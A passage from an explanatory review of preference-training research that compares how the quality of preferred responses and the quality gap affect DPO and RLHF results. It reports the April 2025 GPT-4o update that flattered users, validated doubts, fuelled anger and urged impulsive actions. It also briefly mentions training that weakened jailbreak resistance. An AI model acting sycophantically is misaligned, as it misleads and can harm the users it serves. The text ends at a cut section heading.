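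Models trained on low-quality preferred responses improved less on AlpacaEval 2, but all the trained models still beat the starting model. Experiments covered later show that a gap between two weak responses can be enough for a model to improve. However, Pan, Cai and colleagues ranked the five responses only against one another, so a "low" response may still have been better than what Tülu would have written.

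### Separating quality from the gap

For a cleaner test, Pan, Cai and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback. Four combined high- or low-quality preferred responses with a wide or narrow gap between preferred and rejected responses. The other two reused the preferred responses from the two high-quality datasets but paired them with different rejected responses, so that only the gap changed. The table shows differences between pairs of these datasets, with quality and gap measured in reward-model points.

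| What changed | Preferred quality | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better preferred responses, wide gap | +2.2 | +0.1 | +8.7 |
| Better preferred responses, narrow gap | +3.0 | −0.2 | +7.1 |
| Wider gap, identical preferred responses | 0 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Wider gap, identical preferred responses | 0 | +3.2 | +0.8 |

Better preferred responses raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses raised it by 0.8 to 1.4. The gains from a wider gap could be chance, even averaged over three runs, given the run-to-run variation that Lambert reports for AlpacaEval. Pan, Cai and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from wider gaps with the quality of preferred responses supposedly held constant, but the preferred responses in those comparisons were also better, by 1.4 and 0.6 points respectively.

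These results show that DPO learns from the content of the preferred response as well as from its rank. Pan, Cai and colleagues had to improve the rejected responses along with the preferred ones to hold the gap constant, but the experiment that varied only the rejected responses suggests that this had little effect. A remaining weakness is that they used one reward model to define quality throughout. If that model and AlpacaEval's judge both favor a certain style, part of the apparent effect of quality is an effect of style.

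Kim and colleagues found a smaller effect when they replaced UltraFeedback's preferred responses for the same Tülu model. They had the model write several responses to each prompt and used the one a reward model scored highest as the new preferred response. The model trained on the new pairs beat the one trained on the originals in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round, with responses written by the improved model, the figure was 58.6%, though that model had also received more training. The small gain from the first replacement suggests that UltraFeedback's original preferred responses were not seriously holding Tülu back.

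### A loss in following exact instructions

Training on Open Assistant 2 data with low-quality preferred responses lowered the model's score from 74.3 to 66.5 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. But its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to 15.2, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have concluded that training had helped.

Poor quality can't explain the whole loss, because even the best preferred responses in Open Assistant 2 lowered IFEval to 72.3. Plain SFT on those responses lowered it to 71.5, so the damage didn't depend on comparing them with rejected ones. Perhaps the model became worse at following constraints such as word limits and required keywords because the conversations in this dataset seldom include them.

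Low quality probably explains most of the further drop from 72.3 to 66.5. The low-quality pairs also had a much narrower gap, but the model trained on the best-against-high pairs still scored 72.1, even though their gap was also fairly narrow, at about 1.8 points.

Training on UltraFeedback raised the IFEval score to 76.5 even when the preferred responses were low-quality. Those responses had an average reward-model score of −4.9. The "high" responses in Open Assistant 2 averaged −4.8, yet training on them lowered IFEval to 70.2. Reward-model scores from different sets of prompts are only roughly comparable, but these results suggest that a general quality score can fail to reflect how training on a response affects instruction following.

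## Has preference training made chat models worse, and was the data to blame?

Some chat models were worse at certain tasks after preference training than before, but there is little proof that poor preferred responses were the cause. In one case, poorly chosen prompts were enough to do damage, and in another, the reward signal favoured worse conversation. In other cases, the training method or the model's size also mattered, or several things changed at once.

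### Alpaca-7B and its lost helpfulness

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) make the most direct case against preferred responses. They trained Alpaca-7B to be less harmful, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers to provocative questions. In 47% of its pairs both responses were unsafe, so the preferred one was only less harmful. Duan and colleagues argue that DPO reinforces these unsafe preferred answers.

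One reward model scored the trained models for harmfulness (lower is better), and another scored them for helpfulness (higher is better). In the table, "dataset" means the preferred responses were the ones people picked in PKU-SafeRLHF. "Instructed Alpaca" means Alpaca wrote them with an instruction to avoid harmful content, and the researchers removed that instruction for training.

| Training | Preferred responses | Number | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | MMLU |
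|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.36 | −11.86 | 38.6 |
| DPO | Dataset | 14,016 | −1.02 | −13.39 | 38.6 |
| DPO | Dataset | 297,394 | −3.16 | −13.28 | 37.8 |
| DPO | Alpaca, picked by GPT-3.5 | 14,016 | −0.73 | −10.43 | 38.8 |
| DPO | Instructed Alpaca | 154,176 | −2.97 | −11.88 | 38.6 |
| SFT | Dataset | 14,016 | −0.35 | −12.18 | 33.2 |
| SFT | Instructed Alpaca | 154,176 | −1.44 | −13.53 | 27.0 |
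| D²O | Instructed Alpaca | 154,176 | −4.27 | −13.17 | 38.7 |

DPO on the smaller set of human-labelled pairs lowered helpfulness by 1.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means the model's answer from before DPO would beat its answer from after about 82% of the time. When the researchers kept the rejected responses but used Alpaca's own text as the preferred ones, helpfulness held steady and harmfulness fell further. Duan and colleagues conclude that human labels identify bad responses well but good ones poorly.

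However, this comparison changed the number of preferred responses as well as their quality. Alpaca wrote eleven for each prompt, so the second run had eleven times as many. The contrast between human and machine data is also smaller than it looks, because people only labelled the dataset's responses. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *BeaverTails* that Alpaca-7B wrote the responses, at least for the first release. They sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more common and so gives more varied but often clumsier text.

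Two other rows help separate quantity from quality. Using 297,394 human-labelled pairs instead of 14,016 reduced harmfulness to about the level of the run with Alpaca's own text, but helpfulness stayed at −13.28. Quantity could therefore explain the difference in harmfulness, but probably not in helpfulness. The GPT-3.5 run had as many pairs as the smaller human-labelled run and reduced harmfulness by a similar amount, yet its helpfulness rose by 1.4 points. So a model can become safer without becoming less helpful, and something about the human-labelled pairs probably caused the drop in helpfulness.

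The cause could be the labels rather than the text. Duan and colleagues used labels that ranked responses by harmlessness alone. Under the guidelines of Ji and colleagues, detailed instructions for making an illegal drug count as both helpful and extremely harmful, so a label that is right for harmlessness can be wrong for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which response people found more helpful. The harmlessness labels were also inconsistent, with annotators agreeing on only 61% of comparisons. GPT-3.5 judged harmlessness too, but it may have applied the standard differently, and it judged different responses.

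The dataset's test prompts are also provocative, so a sensible refusal can lower the helpfulness score even if the model converses as well as before. A test on ordinary requests, such as how long to boil an egg, would show whether the model had become worse at normal conversation.

The choice of loss also mattered. On the same 14,016 human-labelled pairs, SimPO raised helpfulness to −2.98. That score calls for caution because it is very far from every other result for this model, and especially because GPT-4 preferred SimPO's answers to the original Alpaca's only 28.7% of the time, compared with 32.4% for DPO's. Although both win rates are below 50%, they don't show that the trained models were worse overall, because ties don't count as wins. For one variant with a win rate of only 21.8%, GPT-4 judged 80.2% of the answers to be at least as good as Alpaca's.

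### Knowledge lost through supervised fine-tuning

The text of the preferred responses can't be the whole cause of the MMLU losses. SFT on the dataset's preferred responses cut the score from 38.6% to 33.2%, and SFT on Alpaca's own text cut it to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But DPO used the same two sets of preferred responses and left the score at 38.6% both times.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 100 times higher for SFT than for DPO. This probably explains much of the difference, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT is more destructive in general. The larger loss on Alpaca's own text also doesn't show that this text was worse, since SFT on it used eleven times as many examples.

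### Training without the dataset's preferred responses

Duan and colleagues' remedy is to discard the dataset's preferred responses and use people's judgement only to identify bad ones. Just lowering the probability of the bad responses isn't enough, because the loss then gives the model nothing to move towards and its general quality can collapse. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D²O), therefore compares each rejected response with K responses that the model wrote itself. The loss is

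−log σ((β/K) Σᵢ log[π(yᵢ | x)/π₀(yᵢ | x)] − α log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Here y₁ to y_K are the model's own responses, y⁻ is the rejected one, and α scales the rejected response's term as β scales the others. In the experiments K was 11, and α and β were both 0.1. When K = 1 and α = β, this is the DPO loss. DPO on the same data treats the eleven responses as eleven separate pairs, whereas D²O averages their changes in log-probability before applying σ, so one harmful response among the eleven has less influence on the update.

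D²O achieved the lowest harmfulness score, and GPT-4, instructed to put harmlessness first, preferred its answers to Alpaca's 61.8% of the time. But helpfulness fell to −13.17, whereas DPO on the same data had kept it at −11.88. Changing the loss function thus lowered helpfulness by 1.3 points, almost as much as the drop that seemed to count against the human-labelled responses. Duan and colleagues acknowledge D²O's lower helpfulness and leave it as an open problem.

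One D²O ablation comes close to changing only the preferred responses. When Alpaca wrote its responses with an instruction to avoid harm, D²O lowered harmfulness from 1.36 to −4.27. Without the instruction, D²O lowered it only to 1.09, so the safer text accounted for nearly all of the gain in safety. The safer text didn't keep helpfulness from falling, and helpfulness was slightly worse with the instruction than without it (−12.45).

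In a separate test on Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, adding preferred responses that GPT-4o had checked for quality raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78 and hardly changed harmfulness. Better preferred responses can therefore help, but the benefit depends on what makes them better.

### The alignment tax

Researchers often call a loss of ability during preference training an alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) uses the term for the forgetting of abilities acquired in pretraining, and reports a pronounced tax in OpenLLaMA-3B. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise between limiting this forgetting and keeping the benefit of RLHF. Other methods that limited the forgetting tended to reduce that benefit. Averaging requires no change to the preference data, so it can recover some ability whether or not the data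 caused the loss.

Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. Their small models became worse on a range of tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it contained a few. They saw the same pattern in programming, even though their preference data contained hardly any code. The small and large models had a similar training recipe and the same kind of data, so bad pairs alone can't explain why the small ones became worse.

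The data may still have contributed. Models with 52 billion parameters had written most of the responses, so the data resembled the largest models' text more than the small models'. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the difference. They also warn that RLHF narrows the range of a model's output, which can distort tests that require a rigid format. For example, their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the original models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. A model may fail such a test because it no longer writes in the expected form, even if it still has the ability being tested.

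Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe losses that a user would notice. Their Chinese chat model introduced itself as ChatGLM after SFT, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also began to produce invalid output in JSON, a text format that other software reads. They call this capability forgetting and suggest two causes. The RLHF data differed from the SFT data, so RLHF may not have exercised the same skills. The reward model may also have missed such details. Even the larger of their two reward models matched human preferences on only 65% of test pairs.

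Neither explanation depends on poor preferred responses. In RLHF the model learns from its own text, and it can start dropping brackets if a missing one doesn't lower the reward. The KL penalty discourages large changes overall, but it gives no extra weight to the few tokens that matter for valid JSON.

As a remedy, Hou and colleagues add the SFT loss on a small set of human-annotated examples for particular tasks. Each training step then raises both the reward and the probability of these correct responses. OpenAI had earlier used a related approach for InstructGPT, mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning to avoid drops in benchmark scores. The ablations in *ChatGLM-RLHF* don't test the added loss, so it isn't clear how much ability it preserves.

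The ChatGLM results also show that an overall score can hide a loss. The table gives scores on AlignBench, a set of Chinese questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Model | Overall | Advanced Chinese | Logic | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, after SFT | 4.58 | 5.17 | 4.02 | 6.55 |
| 6B, after DPO | 4.80 | 4.60 | 3.81 | 7.29 |
| 6B, after PPO | 4.90 | 5.08 | 3.90 | 6.84 |
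| 32B, after SFT | 6.37 | 6.62 | 5.42 | 7.13 |
| 32B, after DPO | 6.68 | 6.41 | 5.60 | 8.34 |
| 32B, after PPO | 6.75 | 6.97 | 6.02 | 8.18 |

The smaller model improved overall but got worse at advanced Chinese and logic. The larger model had fewer declines, consistent with Bai and colleagues' findings. Some of the gains may reflect the judge's bias toward longer responses, since DPO increased the smaller model's average response length from 255 to 428 tokens.

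### Damage from the prompts

The Rufus-Air project shows that a preference dataset can harm a model even when its responses and labels aren't used. In the last stage of training, Chang and colleagues took only the prompts from HH-RLHF. Their model wrote the responses, and an openly available reward model scored them. Training on the unfiltered prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following, though Chang and colleagues don't report by how much.

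They then kept only the 75,815 prompts, out of 112,052, whose original responses had passed their filter for degenerate text. In the final run, which used these prompts, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult user requests and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The score on a test of exact instruction following barely changed, from 80.0% to 80.7%. The model never trained on the original responses, but they helped to identify unsuitable prompts.

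Reinforcement learning on prompts from HelpSteer3 also hurt performance. The reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which couldn't reliably score answers to these more complex prompts. HelpSteer3's preferred responses had scored far higher than HH-RLHF's, so a dataset with good responses can still have prompts that are unsuitable for reinforcement learning because the reward model can't tell good answers from bad ones.

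This finding complicates comparisons between whole datasets. If a model gets worse after training on HH-RLHF, the dataset's short and often poor preferred responses are an obvious possible cause, but its prompts could also be responsible.

### When the signal favours worse conversation

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of this behaviour to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

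These ratings weren't necessarily mistakes, since users may really have liked the answers. But many users lean the same way, which makes this a shared error of the kind Shapira and colleagues analysed.

OpenAI's account is an early assessment, not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI doesn't report a training run that leaves out only the thumbs data, so the size of that data's contribution is unknown.

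The checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar judgements. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. But such trials measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and no check required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

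Training on short-term judgements may also make a model ask fewer questions. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied how models establish that they have understood someone. They took real emotional-support conversations, had a model write the supporter's next message at each point, and used GPT-4 to classify the messages. A Mistral model asked a follow-up question in 20.0% of its messages after SFT and 16.0% after DPO, compared with 27.9% for the human supporters.

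Shaikh and colleagues conclude that current preference data makes models less likely to check their understanding. The evidence from this pair of models is weak, because the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap and simple acknowledgements such as "I see" rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. A plausible cause is that judges usually compare single replies. A reply that gives advice at once can look more helpful than one that asks a question, even if the question would have led to better advice later. If so, neither careful labelling nor better-written advice would solve the problem, because judges still wouldn't see how the rest of the conversation would go.

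### Comparisons that would isolate the cause

To find out whether the preferred responses are to blame, an experiment has to change only those responses. The same applies to the other possible causes.

| Suspected cause | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses | Replace each with a better or worse one | Prompts, rejected responses, number of pairs |
| Labels | Swap the two responses in some pairs | Prompts and the text of both responses |
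| Prompts | Take them from another source | Method of writing and judging responses, number of pairs |
| Training method | Use SFT, DPO or RLHF | Data and distance from the starting model |

Every version should start from the same model, with several random seeds, and the tests should include that starting model. Comparing versions at the same KL divergence from it would be fairer than comparing them after the same number of training steps, because a method that changes the model more will usually have more opportunity to damage it, as the learning rates in the Alpaca experiment suggest.

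Pan, Cai and colleagues come closest to the first comparison with their experiment in which low-quality preferred responses from Open Assistant 2 lowered the model's IFEval score. The model became worse at following exact instructions without a broad loss of knowledge or reasoning. Its MMLU score fell only from 62.1% to 61.2%, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.8% to 77.5%.

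Even this design doesn't control for the quality gap or the source of the text. Pan, Cai and colleagues held the gap roughly constant in their separate test on UltraFeedback. The source also matters. When they mixed in 10% of rejected responses from the model being trained, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with the best preferred responses and from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones, although the average quality of the preferred responses did not change. A test of quality should therefore take the good and poor responses from the same model, for example by having it write many answers to each prompt and putting a high-scoring one in one dataset and a low-scoring one in the other.

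For Alpaca-7B, a fair test would use one new preferred response instead of eleven for each of the 14,016 prompts, and keep the rejected responses, the loss and the number of training steps unchanged. Half of the test prompts should be ordinary requests, so that a model doesn't lose helpfulness points just for refusing to help with a crime.

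## When do poor preferred responses still improve a model?

Poor preferred responses can improve a model if they are better than the rejected ones in a way that carries over to the model's own answers. In the experiments where this worked best, the preferred responses were clearly better and came from a model roughly as good as the one being trained. The gains were smaller when they came from a much weaker model, and training on a few datasets made the model worse even though the preferred responses were better than the rejected ones.

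### Pairs that help where imitation hurts

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the quality gap between two responses, which they call the delta, even if it already writes better than both. They hypothesize that for some natural preference pairs, SFT on the preferred response doesn't help the model or makes it worse, while preference training on the pair lifts the model above the preferred response's quality. They claim only that such pairs exist, so a pair that fails to help doesn't refute the hypothesis.

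The first test used UltraFeedback without any responses from models rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena. The highest-rated remaining model, Vicuna-33B, had a rating of 1,091, compared with 1,103 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1,176 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both Llama models were then trained on the remaining data, using either SFT on the preferred responses or DPO on the pairs. Results were averaged over eight benchmarks.

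| Model | Training | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | None | 57.8 | 18.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3B | SFT | 54.0 | 12.3 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3B | DPO | 59.0 | 22.4 | 76.2 |
| Llama 8B | None | 63.9 | 24.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama 8B | SFT | 56.1 | 8.9 | 59.9 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 64.5 | 26.3 | 81.1 |

SFT lowered the larger model's IFEval score by 18 points and its AlpacaEval 2 score by about two-thirds. DPO on the same preferred responses lowered neither score. SFT used higher learning rates, so these drops may come partly from changing the model more. DPO raised the larger model's average score by only 0.6 points.

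A source's rating doesn't determine the quality of each response, so some of the "weak" responses may have been better than Llama's own. Geng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they defined quality as the number of bold section headings, which they could measure exactly. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. The researchers had the same model write responses with a fixed number of sections, then trained it on those responses.

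| Training | Sections in preferred | Sections in rejected | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

The model usually wrote more than three bold sections, and SFT on responses with three lowered its count. Preference training on pairs that favored three sections over two raised the count to 81. The effect reversed when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses and vanished when both had three sections, so it came from the difference between them. But the resulting model was undesirable because it put almost every word in bold. It had learned from the pairs that more bold text is better, without learning an upper limit.

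A third experiment used general quality again. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts. Its answers were the preferred responses, and answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama were the rejected ones, so no preferred response could be better than what the model already wrote. DPO raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 could be chance, although the three averages are in the order the hypothesis predicts.

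### Matching data from much stronger models

The largest test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The standard preference data for this model cost about $10,000 to create, with GPT-4o choosing among responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge. They also built two similar datasets from other small models. The average score for this test covers eleven benchmarks.

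| Preference data | Preferred source's own average | Trained model's average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 | 12.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 32.8 | 80.4 |

The pairs with lower-quality preferred responses did as well as the standard data. GPT-4o rated those responses 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the standard ones. The pairs' 0.4-point lead means little, because their score of 63.4 is the best result from five seeds. The Tülu team also picked its released model from several seeds, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

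Qwen 3B was no stronger than the starting model on average, but it was much stronger in some subjects. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 and the starting model scored 31.2. The trained model's rise to 42.6 could therefore be ordinary learning from a better source. That cannot explain the gain on IFEval, where Qwen 3B scored 64.0, the starting model 71.3 and the trained model 78.6. On AlpacaEval 2, the trained model scored twice as high as Qwen 3B's 17.8. The preferred responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, so the pairs had not taught the model to be wordy.

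The labels were also noisy. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the same pairs, so about 20% of the labels were flipped if GPT-4o is right. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, so correcting the supposed errors didn't help. The recipe also worked with SimPO (62.4) and with another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose average rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when trained on its own standard preference data.

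### Learning a direction or copying a response

The egg example illustrates how a model might learn to give better answers than its training data contain, although nobody has shown that language models work this way in detail. As before, the answers A (excellent), B (mediocre) and C (bad) start with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the data contain only the preference "B over C". Answer A's probability fell when each answer had its own adjustable number.

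Suppose instead that the model can adjust only one number, the weight on a quality that all three answers share. A has 3 units of this quality, B has 2 and C has 1. The model can learn "B over C" only by raising the weight. Raising it by 1 multiplies the three probabilities by exp(3), exp(2) and exp(1), and after rescaling they are 0.83 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.02 for C. A gains the most, although it appears in no pair. The DPO loss falls, but B loses half its probability despite being the preferred response.

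The model could also learn something else from the same pair, because B differs from C in hedging ("it depends") too. If the model learns to hedge, which neither A nor C does, the same calculation lowers A to 0.40. A single pair doesn't determine which difference the model learns. Over many pairs, the model should learn whatever most consistently separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones, so a poor preferred response helps if learning that difference also makes answers better than that response more likely.

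Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. They represent each classifier as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, where its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. Two teachers label random examples, and a student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's. On average, each training step moves the student's arrow along the difference between the teachers' arrows. Because the better teacher's arrow is closer to the correct one, this difference points partly towards the correct arrow, however poor both teachers are.

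The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors and pushes the student sideways. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so this push rarely reinforces the student's own errors, which would do the most harm. A student that trains for the right length of time therefore improves. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such teacher pairs help when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

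The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all the errors in that example are unrelated, the same geometry gives the student a best possible result of about 80.2%. Training for too long would lower that to about 57%, because the student's arrow would end up pointing along the difference between the teachers. The theorem therefore explains why training on weak pairs can help, but not why Tülu gained as much as six points. Its assumption is also optimistic for language models, which learn from much of the same text and probably share many errors.

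### When a positive gap isn't enough

Geng and colleagues tested how the size of the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses affects training. They paired responses from seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each of the 21 possible pairings. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's average performance rose with the gap in these scores until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The standard Tülu 3 data followed the same curve.

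Similarly, the quality of the preferred responses mattered while their source was weaker than the starting model, but made little difference once the source was at least as strong. Pairs whose preferred responses came from Qwen 1.5B, which was 11.4 points weaker than the starting model, helped less than the quality gap between their preferred and rejected responses would predict.

Training on two datasets made the model worse. Both contained preferred responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected responses from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. The text was the best available and the larger model was better on average, but the probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than the model's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one also suppresses good behaviour. They haven't tested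 this explanation.

The same gap between preferred and rejected responses can improve one ability and weaken another. The pairs that did so well on the eleven benchmarks lowered Tülu's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. The standard data lowered it to 79.1. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so training Tülu to prefer Qwen 3B's answers may have made it easier to jailbreak too. That can't fully explain the drop, because Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B, and the pairs made from those two still lowered the score to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts shared by all these datasets are partly responsible.

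Preference training sometimes improves accuracy on one kind of question without improving it much on others. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write several biographies for each of many famous people, and preferred those with a larger share of supported facts. Most of the five training methods they tried made new biographies more accurate, but accuracy on other kinds of questions barely rose or even fell. In a similar test with a Llama 2 model, training changed less than a third as many word choices on other topics as it did in biographies. They also found that adding more pairs, or better ones, doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Adding pairs about single facts raised it by 3.45% on average, perhaps because comparing whole biographies doesn't show which fact was wrong.

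### Does the gap or the quality matter more?

These results seem to contradict Pan, Cai and colleagues, who found that the quality of the preferred responses mattered much more than the gap. Both groups started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but they did almost everything else differently.

| | Geng and colleagues | Pan, Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100,000 from the Tülu 3 data | 4,603 from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback |
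| Pairs | One Qwen model always preferred to a smaller one | Responses from mixed sources, ranked for each prompt |
| Measure of quality | GPT-4o, from 1 to 5 | A reward model, with no fixed scale |
| Training settings | Tuned for each dataset | The same for every dataset |
| Main result | Average of eleven benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |

The choice of test explains part of the conflict. In the UltraFeedback experiment by Pan, Cai and colleagues, better preferred responses added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.1 on grade-school mathematics and 0.9 on IFEval. A gain of 10.7 points on one benchmark raises an average of eleven by only about one point. Geng and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 scores also depended heavily on the source of the data, ranging from 15.8 to 36.1 across their three datasets from small models. The quality of the preferred responses therefore probably matters more for open-ended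 conversation than their averages suggest. Other factors matter too, since training on the Qwen 3B pairs gave a slightly higher AlpacaEval 2 score than training on the standard Tülu 3 data, even though the Qwen pairs had worse preferred responses.

The results may also differ because the two studies covered different ranges of gap size and response quality. According to Geng and colleagues, the gap stops mattering once it is large enough, and quality stops mattering once it reaches the model's own level. If most of the gaps in the other study were already large and many of its preferred responses were worse than Tülu's own, quality would appear to matter more than the gap in that study. This is hard to check because the two quality scales can't be converted into each other, and Pan, Cai and colleagues don't report how Tülu's own answers would score on theirs.

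Another possible reason is that the gap was consistent. When one model always writes the preferred response and its smaller sibling the rejected one, the same differences recur across prompts. Geng and colleagues read some of these pairs and found that the larger model more often got the sum right, gave more detail or explained a short answer. Responses from mixed sources may differ in a new way each time, so the model would have fewer shared differences to learn and be more likely to copy the text.

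The theories differ on whether what a model learns from one response affects others. Pan, Cai and colleagues prove that DPO gives a model no signal to make an excellent response more likely if that response is missing from the data. Their proof treats the change in each response's log-probability as a separate quantity. In Geng and colleagues' theorem, all the examples share the same parameters, so what the model learns from one carries over to others. A real language model also shares parameters across examples, but it has enough of them to learn a good deal about particular responses too.

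Neither study supports ignoring both quality and gap. Pan, Cai and colleagues tried four combinations of the two on UltraFeedback, and low quality with a narrow gap gave the worst result on both AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval. Training on this combination still raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 21.3, but it lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 72.3.

### How Olmo 3 used the idea

The Allen Institute for AI used this approach to train its Olmo 3 models, which it released with all their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. Geng was on the team, so it isn't an independent replication.

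One version, Olmo 3 Think, reasons at length before it answers. Its preference pairs used preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. On a 7-billion-parameter development model, SFT on the preferred responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The pattern matches the Llama experiment, but these preferred responses weren't poor in the same sense, because Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the responses were still worse than the examples the model had already learned from. DPO also lowered the model's IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2.

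For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, Ettinger and colleagues first tried to update their older method, in which a GPT model judges responses from many models, by using a better judge and newer models to write the responses. Training on the new pairs still improved the starting model, but on average no more than training on the older data did. They attribute this to a lack of contrast, since nearly all the responses were now good. They then made sure that weak models contributed responses to every prompt, and always used the worst response as the rejected one.

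| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 83.2 |
| Older judged pairs (OLMo 2) | 55.5 | 35.2 | 84.5 |
| New judged pairs | 55.4 | 47.5 | 80.8 |
| New judged pairs, weak models included | 56.3 | 44.4 | 81.9 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 82.3 |
| Large model over small, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 | 78.6 |
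| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 83.0 |

Widening the gap raised the average by two points but did not improve the AlpacaEval 2 score, where the new judged pairs had already done well. This fits the idea that conversation scores depend more on the preferred text, and other abilities more on the contrast. Combining both kinds of pair gave the best average, although about two-thirds of its lead over the unjudged pairs came from one reasoning test, BigBench Hard.

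AlpacaEval scores rose until the model had trained on roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stopped improving or fell, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising at that point. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, which is broadly in line with the theorem.

The team also had to keep the model from simply learning to write longer answers. Large models tend to write longer answers than small ones, and GPT judges tend to rate long answers higher. About a fifth of the pairs of each kind had a preferred response more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on some mathematics tests, but people almost always liked it better in the team's informal trials. After reinforcement learning,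 it also outperformed the version trained without the length limit. Ettinger and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning capped the smaller model's answers at about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model could fit more useful reasoning into that space.

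## How can bad pairs be detected?

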